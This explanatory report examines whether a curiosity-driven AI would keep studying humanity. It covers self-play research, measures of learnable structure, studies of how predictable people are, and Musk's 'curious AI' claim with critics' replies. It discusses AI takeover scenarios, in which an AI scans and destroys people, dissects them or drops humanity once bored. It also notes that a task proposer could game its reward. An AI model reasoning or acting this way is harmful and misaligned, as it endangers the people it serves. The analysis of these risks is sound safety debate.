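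The definition covers an AI that makes its own material, because it allows a system to be its own observer, as when a program learns from games against itself. But it sets no minimum speed for the observer's learning. A source that became slightly more surprising every century could qualify, and a curious AI would still leave it for one it could learn from faster.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a language model that sets its own exercises, partly because they thought a superintelligent system might learn little from human tasks. The same model proposes the exercises and solves them. It must predict a short Python program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. A computer checks every answer by running the code. It also rejects proposed programs that crash, use certain risky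 software packages or give different results when run twice.

The solver earns 1 point for a correct answer. To reward the proposer, the system has the solver attempt each task several times and calculates the share of attempts that succeed, *r̄*:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at a task. If two succeed, *r̄* is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. If six succeed, the reward is 0.25. If all or none succeed, the reward is zero, because the task is either too easy or too hard. The reward is highest for tasks that the solver rarely completes (0.875 for one success in eight, compared with 0.5 for four), although Zhao and colleagues describe the rule as favouring moderate difficulty.

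This reward is only a proxy for learning progress. In principle, the proposer could create its own noisy television by writing a program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess whether the output will be 0 or 1. About half the guesses would be right, so the proposer would earn about 0.5 each time, although the solver would learn nothing.

In practice, the models did learn. The table shows their average scores on standard coding and mathematics tests, with the two subjects weighted equally.

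| Size of the starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| 14 billion parameters | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its type, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. The new model had practised only on coding exercises it made itself, but most of its gain came in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Larger models gained more, which suggests that self-made exercises don't lose their value as soon as the learner becomes more capable.

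The proposer's reward contributed little in a test on a different 7-billion-parameter model, where the full method scored 46.8 and a version that trained only the solver scored 45.4. The proposer normally sees its earlier tasks with an instruction to produce something different. When the researchers stopped showing it those tasks, the score was lower still, at 43.8. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, because the starting models had already learned to write code and solve problems.

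### Tasks without answer keys, and worlds from a prompt

Later systems extend the method to other kinds of work. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes SSR, a system in which a single model alternates between planting bugs in software and fixing them. Software still offers a fairly clear test of success. *SCOPE* (2026) covers writing and research questions with many acceptable answers, so the model grades itself against a list of criteria. It reports gains that carry over to other tasks. *G-Zero* (2026) also works without an outside check, by having a proposer look for the model's blind spots and supply hints about them.

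Other systems generate places to explore. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced a Google DeepMind model that turns a written description into a world a user can move through at 24 frames per second. A prototype opened to some American subscribers in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* reports that Google has announced an extension using real locations from Street View. The researchers told heise online that they mainly had robotics and disaster simulation in mind.

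Generated worlds could make it easy to give an AI many kinds of practice. At its release, though, Genie 3 kept a world consistent for only a few minutes, which is long enough to practise crossing a room but not to watch a town change. The generating model also determines how things behave in such a world, so an AI that studied it closely might learn the model's mistakes.

### Why the supply tends to dry up

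Some systems stall because people fixed the range of possible tasks in advance. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. The novelty of its abilities began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stall too once its walkers can cross every terrain it can make, because its gaps and stumps have maximum sizes.

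A language model can describe almost any task, but the tasks it proposes may cover only a narrow range. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the models proposing tasks stagnated early in training, around when the models solving them stopped improving. Standard measures of variety in wording did not detect this. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two ways tasks can look more varied than they are. Differently worded questions may need the same reasoning, such as a puzzle about trains and one about filling a bath. A system that checks for variety only within the current batch may also repeat kinds of task from earlier batches.

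Systems can create their own tasks more easily in games, because the rules determine who has won and a stronger opponent automatically poses a harder problem. A model that proposes questions in ordinary language can earn its reward without understanding why a question is hard. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) adds that, without an outside check, models tend to propose tidy, familiar tasks and neglect subtle metaphors or rare paradoxes.

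The outside check may matter more than the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested self-play on predicting program outputs, in Python and in a tiny artificial language with 15 operations. When the researchers removed the step that runs proposed tasks to see whether they are valid, training collapsed irreversibly, whatever reward they used. A self-teaching AI therefore seems to need something outside its own judgement to correct it. But a computer or a laboratory can provide that correction, so this need doesn't by itself give the AI a reason to keep people around.

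### Borrowing a human sense of what is interesting

Current systems also benefit from human material. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes a method that shows the proposer a few examples labelled by people. This delays the plateau, but pulls the tasks towards the topics those people chose. Another method, SPICE, writes its questions from existing documents. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that SPICE still depends on text that people wrote, and concludes that fully self-driven improvement remains an open problem.

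Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, used human taste more directly. They worried that an agent seeking learning progress could spend forever on trivial variations, such as new ways to arrange cutlery. They therefore added a language model that had learned from human text what people tend to find interesting. Whenever the model classified a task as boring, the system made the agent a thousand times less likely to practise it.

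One of their tests used Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game about gathering materials and making tools. The researchers treated 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones that involved repeating them, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. They also added 1,023 impossible tasks as distractions. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

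| How the agent chose its tasks | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | All possible tasks learned, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress, with the judge | 14 | 82 |

An agent that cares only about learning progress has no reason to avoid trivial tasks. It might be content to collect seven pieces of wood and then eight, as long as each new number taught it something. But the judge also helped by the agent's own standard, because the agent learned more tasks in total, including more boring ones. A curious AI might therefore value human taste as a guide to what is worth learning. However, the judge in this experiment was a language model that had already been trained, so an AI could keep a copy of the model and its training text without keeping the people who wrote the text.

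### Can an AI learn from a program it wrote?

Algorithmic information theory also raises an objection to self-made worlds. It defines the information in some data as the length of the shortest program that produces them. Suppose an AI writes a world as a 10,000-bit program that takes no outside input and makes no random choices. The program and the number of steps, which adds about 40 bits, are enough to describe everything that happens in the world's first trillion steps. By this measure, however long the program runs, it creates almost no information beyond what the AI already had when it finished writing it.

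Finzi and colleagues reply that this measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing time. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning method can both be described briefly, so the measure implies that the program has learned almost nothing. Yet after thousands of hours of computing, its network holds megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the theory behind the measure is clearly missing something.

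They propose a measure called epiplexity, which counts what an observer with limited time can learn. Among all the models *P* that run within a time limit *T*, they choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data *X*, counting both the model and the data encoded with its help:

$$P^* = \underset{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\ \{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\}$$

The length of the chosen model, |*P*\*|, is the epiplexity. The rest of the description is what still looks random to that observer.

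They tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its current state and the states of its two neighbours. Language models received a starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | What still looked random | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Little | Little |
| 30 | Nearly everything | Almost none |
| 54 | A moderate amount | A lot |

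These rules are almost equally short and take the same computing time to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. A limited observer can therefore learn a great deal from a deterministic world, although finding the right world may be most of the work. Finzi and colleagues also prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator contains almost no structure for such an observer, so an AI rewarded for epiplexity would gain little from the seed-and-reveal device.

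It is less certain how much structure a short program can create. Finzi and colleagues prove that some data contain structure that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, assuming certain standard cryptographic tools are secure. Logarithmic growth is much slower than the growth they see in some natural data. They suspect but haven't proved that the best model of a program's output can be larger than the program by any amount.

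As with the Game of Life, a more powerful observer can also find less to learn. Finzi and colleagues measured this in another experiment with rule 54, comparing one kind of model that predicted the final row directly with another that could work through the steps in between. With a small computing budget, the direct model did better. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step model suddenly did better with a much shorter description, probably because it had learned the rule itself, and the measured structure dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues consider this unusual and expect extra computing power to reveal more structure in most natural data.

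This problem is more pressing in a world the AI made itself, because the AI must run the world to observe it. It could then "predict" any event by running the same program first. It has something to learn only if it must predict faster than the program runs. For example, if simulating a planet's weather took a day but the AI had one second to forecast it, the AI would need to learn about storms. So the AI's reward might determine whether it could keep learning from a world forever or would gain nothing from it.

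### What this means for step 3

The experiments support the idea that an AI can learn from itself. AlphaZero surpassed human players without studying their games, and Absolute Zero improved at mathematics by setting itself programming exercises. Both relied on a dependable way to check whether they had succeeded, which a superintelligence could also have in mathematics, engineering and much of science.

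The evidence that such a source lasts is weaker. But step 3 doesn't require a single world that never runs out, because an AI could study one for a month, as AdA did, and then build another. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) automates part of this process. A language model writes new environments as code, and a judge compares each one with the most similar earlier tasks to decide whether it is interestingly new. It is hard to build a world from which the AI can learn something it couldn't learn from the last one, and the language-model proposers of 2026 often fail at this.

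A superintelligence might avoid those failures, since researchers have already found ways to reduce some of them and a more capable system might find better ones. The successes still don't establish step 3. They show that self-made material can teach an AI a good deal for a while, but none of the experiments measured how much the AI would have learned by putting the same effort into studying people.

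## 2010 to 2026: How much about people remains to be learned

Step 2 of the saturation argument holds that the amount an AI can still learn from people shrinks over time. The growth rates described earlier imply this for any source whose rules never change, but they don't show how far the decline has gone. Studies of how well researchers and machines predict people give some idea.

A prediction can be poor because the predictor has missed a learnable pattern in its data, because it lacks data that someone could collect, or because no amount of data or learning could improve it. Only the first two causes could keep a curious AI interested.

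### When to leave a quiet source

An AI can't directly observe which of these explanations is correct, so it has to judge from its own record of progress. *Interestingness is an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, a 2026 position paper by Schmidhuber and Herrmann, defines interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from engaging further with something. An agent that followed this definition might stop engaging with people while it still had a lot to learn about them, if it no longer expected to learn more.

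Herrmann and Schmidhuber work out when past progress is a guide to future progress. Imagine an observer that tries more and more complicated models of some data. A model of 150 bits shortens the total description, including the model itself. The observer then tries every model of up to 200 bits and finds nothing better. The difference, here 50 bits, is the stagnation length *s*. The chance that any longer model will do better is roughly

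$$P(\text{further progress}) \approx 2^{-s}$$

Ten more bits without success make further progress about a thousand times less likely. The formula is accurate only up to a factor that depends on the length of the data, so a short stagnation proves little. The number and size of earlier breakthroughs hardly affect the chance of further progress.

How much further progress the observer can expect also depends on where it assumes data come from. It might assume that a monkey types the data at random, or that the monkey types random computer programs and the data are their output. If the best description so far takes 1,000 bits, further progress is about 800 times as likely under the second assumption, and would save about 400 bits instead of 2. If the observer also assumes that slow programs are rare, it should expect almost no further progress, because it would probably have found any better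 description already.

No real observer could search this thoroughly, because the running times in the theorem soon exceed what any computer could manage. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ran experiments with three simple kinds of program, allowing each program up to 100,000 steps:

- about 120 million tag systems, which repeatedly remove symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end
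- about 34 million starting rows for Rule 110, which updates a row of cells in the same way as the rules in the previous section
- about 2.3 billion programs in Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight instructions.

Different programs often print the same output, and the shorter one sometimes takes longer to run, so an observer that allows more running time can sometimes find a shorter description. In all three systems, the average remaining saving shrank towards zero as more steps passed since the last saving.

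An AI that had studied people hard for a long time without progress would therefore usually do better with a source it had learned from more recently. But the evidence that little remains to be learned comes from effort without progress, so an AI that ignored people for a century would have no more of it than when it stopped studying them. The results also concern fixed strings of data, so they may not carry over to people, who change.

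The rule could also make an AI leave too soon. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that living things and the weather may have regularities at many scales, so that each discovery uncovers new puzzles, but they don't yet have a formal theory of such sources. A long history of discoveries might then be better evidence of whether more remain than a recent period without any. If humanity is such a source, an AI that relied only on the time since its last breakthrough could abandon people just before the next one.

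### Why lives are hard to predict

In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues used mobile phone records to estimate how well an ideal algorithm could predict where people would go next. The limit was high because most people spend most of their time in a few places. The course of a person's life is much harder to predict.

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which researchers held in 2017 and reported in 2020. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), interviewers had visited more than 4,200 American families six times over 15 years. Contestants submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the household had gone short of necessities. All the models did poorly. The best prediction of grades had an *R*² of 0.19, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. Its typical error was only 10% smaller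 than that from guessing the average.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse than the winning model predicted. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 and reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. A girl they call Hennessey had a predicted average of 2.71 and reported 1.25. At age 9 she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. In the interview she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

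Lundberg and colleagues split the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

$$\text{prediction error} = \text{irreducible error} + \text{learning error}$$

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among children whose recorded data are identical. It is irreducible only for a particular set of data, so it covers more than irreducible unpredictability as used here. Hennessey's result counts as irreducible error, but a better survey question might have made her grades much easier to predict. Charles moved to the basement years after the data collection ended at age 9. An AI that observed him every day would have known about the move at once, even if it could never have foreseen it.

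Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for children with the same data. By studying more children, a model could learn more of the patterns it missed. The contestants had 12,942 pieces of information about each child but only 2,121 children to learn from. A model that uses just 1,000 pieces of information and allows each pair to interact has 500,500 numbers to estimate. The contest is therefore weak evidence that lives are inherently unpredictable.

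Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, extended the test to 484 outcomes and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Compared with a simple model that used a single piece of information, the elaborate models improved *R*² by a median of only 0.01. Height was among the easiest outcomes to predict, with an *R*² of 0.62, but a model that used only a child's sex and height at age 9 did as well as the best of the thousands trained.

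These methods evidently found little hidden structure in the survey. Other methods might find more, and Cantrell and colleagues name several recent ones that they didn't test. Better questions might help too. In a study the team cites, a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large government register did, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. An AI could get some of the missing data by asking people.

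### Centaur and the structure of choices

Laboratory experiments provide much more data, but about much simpler behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychological experiments. For each choice, Centaur read a description of the experiment and of everything the participant had done so far.

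The table gives the average description length of a choice in nats, so lower numbers are better. Psychologists had designed the specialised models for particular kinds of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A familiar game with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

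A model would score 0.44 if it always gave a 64% chance to the option that the person then chose, and 0.56 if it always gave that option a 57% chance. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments, so psychologists' theories had missed some patterns that a model could learn.

The amount was modest, though. If Centaur's gain over Llama in the first row held for all 10.7 million choices, it would save about 2 million bits, not counting the size of the model. The seed-and-reveal device described earlier saves more than 400 times as much in one cycle.

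Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve one theory of how people make decisions. In an experiment with fewer than 100 participants, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had each rated as good or bad. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure that penalises both poor fit and extra parameters, while Centaur scored a much better 72.5. Among the choices that only Centaur had predicted well, the researchers found that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the new formula scored 71.7. One short formula therefore captured everything useful that Centaur had learned about this experiment. The choices that the formula still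 fails to predict may be inherently unpredictable, or may depend on facts about the participants that the experimenters never recorded.

Critics doubt that Centaur understands the experiments. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four experiments or replaced them with an order always to choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four. In two, it did so even when it was given only the participants' earlier key presses. It did best with the original text, but it evidently also relied on participants' habits, such as repeating or alternating responses.

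*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks basic limits of human cognition and behaves absurdly when experimenters make simple changes to a task. Science (2025) reported critics' examples of Centaur recalling far more digits than people can and responding at superhuman speed. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, accept that it predicts choices well but argue that the behaviour it generates by itself differs systematically from people's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) concludes that Centaur is on the way to a model of behaviour without cognition.

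These criticisms matter less to a curious AI than to a psychologist. An agent rewarded for predicting key presses gets as much reward from noticing a habit of alternating between keys as from a theory of the mind, so it might exhaust its reward from people without understanding them. But psychologists already know a good deal about how many digits people can remember, so Centaur's mistakes about this reflect structure it hasn't learned rather than human randomness.

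A larger dataset gives further evidence that current models have more to learn. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further as assistants. Newer base models predicted people better than older ones. The further training made predictions worse, especially in newer models. An assistant may thus predict people poorly partly because its developers trained it to give correct answers, which people often don't give.

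### Simulating one person at a time

Centaur can predict a new participant fairly well because people resemble each other. Other researchers have tried to capture what makes a particular person different. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. A language model then tried to answer survey questions as each person would. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that in the original version, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

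A revised version from 2026 uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the main simulations. It shows how much each kind of information contributes.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's age, race, politics and similar details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's answers to other questions | 72.8% |
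| The same, using a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

An observer who knows nothing about a person and guesses that they hold the country's most popular opinions is right well over half the time. Two hours of conversation and a long questionnaire raise that accuracy by 13.5 percentage points.

An ideal observer could predict people's answers more accurately than the 79.5% rate at which people repeated them. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 80% of the time, more or less at random. Their answers on two occasions would agree only 68% of the time, but an observer who always guessed yes would be right 80% of the time. If every question had two options and everyone wavered equally, a 79.5% rate of agreement would let an ideal observer be right about 88% of the time. The true limit for this survey is unknown,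 but the simulations may be further from it than they appear.

The learning still slows quickly. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Compared with the simulations that used only personal details, about 24 minutes of conversation added 6.7 percentage points, and the other 96 minutes added 2.3, about a twelfth as much per minute.

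The interviews didn't help the simulations predict choices in economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. People's own choices were very consistent, with a correlation of 0.90 between sessions two weeks apart, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation between people's choices and those of the simulations based on interviews or surveys was only 0.45 to 0.50, slightly lower than for the simulations based on a few personal details. Since people's choices were so stable, inherent unpredictability can't explain most of the failure. Either the interviews left out what mattered, or the model failed to use it.

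Other studies also find that models know much more about the typical person than about anyone in particular. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes simulations of 2,058 Americans who had each answered hundreds of questions. The simulations were right about 72% of the time, or 88% as often as people gave the same answers when asked again. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) applies a harder test by checking whether the simulations correctly rank people on each question. The correlation between simulated and real answers was about as weak as the one between height and intelligence. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that models often predict personality scores close to the average, so they can have a low average error while learning little about the individual.

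### How much structure is in human writing?

Surveys and experiments capture a small part of what people do. Writing captures more, and Hilberg's reanalysis of Shannon's data suggested that the learnable structure in a text grows as a power of its length. The evidence was thin because Hilberg had only about a dozen data points, according to *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011). The modern form of his hypothesis is that the learnable structure in *n* words grows in proportion to *n*<sup>β</sup>, with β between 0 and 1.

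Hilberg originally proposed that β was 0.5 and that text had no irreducible unpredictability. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) calls this version too strong. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) acknowledges that most researchers think some unpredictability is irreducible, but treats Hilberg's view as a possibility worth studying. If Hilberg were right, an ideal reader could in the long run learn to predict almost everything people write.

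Estimates of β have risen. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, points out that Hilberg's data covered passages of at most 100 characters. Later researchers ran a compression program on billions of words and got about 0.8, with little difference between languages or writing systems.

The change affects how quickly an AI would get bored. With β at 0.8, a hundred times as much text reduces the compression progress from each further word by a factor of only 2.5, instead of 10, and increases the total learnable structure 40-fold. An agent rewarded only for improving its next-word predictions would still lose interest fast, because its reward per word would fall about 250-fold.

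The figure of 0.8 is uncertain because the compression program is not an ideal learner. If β is 0.8, one theory Dębowski discusses predicts that the excess error of language models falls in proportion to *n*<sup>−0.2</sup>. An influential early measurement showed a slower decline, with an exponent of about −0.095, but results vary widely between studies. A slow decline could mean that language has more structure than the estimate suggests, or that the models learn inefficiently.

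It is also unclear how much of this structure is about people. Dębowski illustrates Hilberg's hypothesis with an artificial source that produces an endless series of statements. Each topic has one fact, settled in advance by a coin flip, and each statement gives the fact for one topic. Some topics come up constantly and others very rarely. A reader learns something only from the first statement on each topic. If the number of topics mentioned in *n* statements is exactly *n*<sup>0.8</sup>, the reader learns something from about a quarter of the first thousand statements, but from only about one in sixteen of the first million.

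This source contains only a large stock of unchanging facts, with no psychology or culture. Much of the learnable structure in human writing may likewise come from facts about rivers, proteins and stars, which an AI could study directly. So even if human writing is an inexhaustible subject, Hilberg's hypothesis is not strong evidence that people themselves are.

### People in general, each person and a changing culture

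An AI could run out of things to learn about people in general long before it had learned what distinguishes each person. Even if it knew both, it could still have to keep up with a changing culture.

Models already describe the opinions of large groups quite well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares predicted and actual answers to survey questions that its model hadn't seen. On average, about 4.5% of respondents would have had to change their answers to make the two match. Using the national figures instead gave an error of 5.6%. Questions like these leave little room for improvement, but opinion surveys are an easy case. Newer base models have steadily improved in psychological experiments, which suggests that current AI still has more to learn about general psychology. A superintelligence might learn the rest quickly, because every person it observed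 would provide evidence about all the others.

Knowledge about one person carries over only partly to the next, so an AI would have to learn some things separately about each of eight billion people. If 24 minutes of conversation were enough to learn most of what Park and colleagues' simulations gained from interviews, an AI holding a million conversations at once could interview everyone on Earth in about four and a half months. After that, it would need only about 6,000 simultaneous conversations to keep up with the roughly 130 million people born each year, once they were old enough to talk. These estimates cover only the information that helps predict survey answers. Learning how each person would behave in a game, a marriage or a war would take far longer, and might require observing them in those situations.

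Training on other people's answers also made new people easier to predict. The smaller model in Park and colleagues' study predicted 69.0% of answers correctly before this training and 75.2% after it, given the same information about each person. An AI might therefore have less to learn from each new person as it studied more people.

**A changing culture.** Hilberg's hypothesis treats language as a source whose rules stay the same, so β doesn't measure renewal. A survey repeated after two weeks doesn't measure it either, because most customs and institutions take longer to change. Researchers could measure renewal by freezing a model's knowledge at some date and tracking how much worse it became at predicting people each year. They would have to separate new facts, such as the name of a president, from new regularities, such as a different way of choosing presidents. A model could look up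 the name and be nearly as accurate as before, but a new way of choosing presidents might change how politicians campaign, what newspapers print and whom voters trust.

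## 2023 to 2026: Musk's claim that humanity stays interesting, and the replies

Elon Musk says that a curious AI would want to see what humanity does next. His argument depends on humanity continuing to do new things. His critics reply that such an AI might study people without keeping them alive or treating them well, and that it could use the same resources to make something more interesting.

### The claim since 2023

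In April 2023 Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he planned a rival to ChatGPT called TruthGPT, which would try to understand the nature of the universe. He argued that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it (Fortune, *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’*, 2023). When he introduced xAI that July, he added a comparison he still uses. He said in the talk Shin reported that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together are probably less interesting than humanity.

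Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes Musk's reasons for preferring curiosity to moral rules. He said that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use, and he worried that the AI might turn the rules into their opposite. He called curiosity the best idea he could come up with for making AI safe.

Musk has continued to make the claim, with varying confidence. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose stated mission includes the aim to "understand the true nature of the universe", City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions* reports. In July 2026, he said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that he thought a truth-seeking and curious AI "will foster humanity". In an interview broadcast in October, he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that a human civilisation on several planets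 would be far more worth studying than a barren universe, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). But in the same interview, which Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) also covers, he said that humans could hardly stay in control of so much digital intelligence, and "I hope the AI is nice to us."

### Four goals that fit Musk's words

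Musk hasn't defined curiosity or said that he means learning progress. His remarks fit at least four goals, and an AI would treat people differently under each.

| What the AI might want | What Musk has said | An easy way to get it |
|---|---|---|
| To know everything about the universe | xAI's mission is to understand the universe | Make the universe simpler |
| To have complicated things around | Earth is more interesting than Mars | Make things more complicated than people |
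| To find out what becomes of humanity | An AI would want to see how humanity develops | Let people carry on, or end the story early |
| To keep learning | Engineers discard simulations that teach them nothing | Study whatever is most instructive at the moment |

Musk made the remark in the last row during a November 2025 conversation with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, transcribed by The Singju Post. He was explaining why he thinks the most interesting outcome is the most likely if our world is a simulation. SpaceX throws away dull simulations of rocket flights, he said, because "we don't learn anything from those". Tesla already has plenty of data on driving along a straight road on a sunny day, so it looks for cases like a near-collision on a winding road in bad weather. He told Patel the same thing in February 2026, adding that people stop spending effort on a boring simulation and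 terminate it.

This is very close to the saturation argument. Musk accepts that an observer loses interest in a source once it can learn nothing more from it, and may then switch it off. He can hope that a curious AI will keep people only if he believes that humanity, unlike a drive in sunny weather, will go on producing cases the AI hasn't seen.

### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander replied three days after the xAI talk, in the post that quotes Musk's remarks. He argued that a maximally curious AI would be dangerous, and that Musk couldn't reliably build one anyway.

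Alexander pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies usually fare badly as a result. An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, and make half the world suffer so that it could compare them. Even if flourishing did interest it, it might soon lose interest. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

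Alexander's rat example shows that an observer's interest in a species can outlast its interest in that species' welfare. It is weaker evidence that the observer will lose interest in the species altogether, because the scientists had answered one question about rats without running out of others, and laboratories still keep rats today.

Alexander also argues that an intact society may be inefficient to study. An AI could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations. If crude simulations took fewer resources, it might prefer them. He compares these to the residents of the computer game SimCity, who are little more than a set of preferences about traffic. In Astral Codex Ten, he predicted that the AI would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and run mostly crude simulations of them. It would then simulate a trillion other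 intelligent beings before moving on to something else, such as taking the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

His doubts about building such an AI concern training. Suppose xAI rewards an AI whenever it acts curious, and the AI learns to explore lost Mayan cities and the moons of Neptune. Several goals would produce this behaviour. The AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, in which case an empty solar system would suit it best. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would complicate matters. Or it might be drawn to complexity, and replace people with random noise.

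An AI that wanted learning progress would avoid two of these outcomes, because neither an empty solar system nor noise would teach it anything more. The ban on children is a different kind of problem, because it would end most of the renewal that Musk's hope depends on. Alexander also suspected that something dull would satisfy most formal definitions of curiosity better than anything people would find interesting. The seed-and-reveal device is an example of this for compression progress.

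He thought obedience would be a safer goal, at least at first. Musk could order an obedient AI to be as curious as possible, and to stop if it began to vivisect people. If he gave it curiosity as its only goal, he would have no way to stop it if he changed his mind.

### The exchange with Dwarkesh Patel

In the interview of February 2026, Patel pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to set up protected zones for them. In an earlier interview, Axios's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he had used a similar comparison as a warning, saying that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed them into a very small habitat. The two remarks are compatible, because a reserve protects whatever habitat is left. If the comparison holds,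 people would survive in a small part of the territory they have now.

Musk then argued that humans are more interesting than rocks. Patel replied that they are not as interesting as what the AI could turn them into. Musk agreed that most of what colonises the galaxy will be robots, but gave two reasons why an AI would still keep people. The first was that understanding the universe takes different types of intelligence as well as a large amount of it, and another copy of the same robot adds very little. The second was that eliminating humanity would free enough resources for only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, while the AI would lose the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how people might evolve.

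Patel suggested that the AI could leave humans on Earth and also make a million varieties of robot, which would get their own star systems. Musk didn't dispute this, and said only that he doesn't expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than they are. He had conceded earlier that his predictions were probabilities, and that Grok, xAI's model, might not follow its mission.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Musk had compared humanity only with trivial alternatives. An AI that maximises something looks for the best available use of its resources, so it wouldn't keep humans just because they are more interesting than rocks or identical robots. If it cares about variety, it can make varied robots. Mowshowitz also doubted that leaving people alone to see what happens would be the most interesting thing an AI could do with the universe. He noted that if the AI wants to know where humanity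 will go, its future is easiest to predict if it goes nowhere.

These objections defeat the argument that people are safe because they are more interesting than Mars, but they are weaker against Musk's remark about the bad bargain. An AI driven by curiosity would have reason to keep people if they taught it more than it would learn by using their matter and energy for something else, even if they weren't the most interesting thing in the universe. If it already has a million varieties of robot, one more variety may not teach it much.

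### Musk's case at its strongest

Musk's remarks contain a better argument than the comparison with rocks, and it works even for an AI that wants only learning progress.

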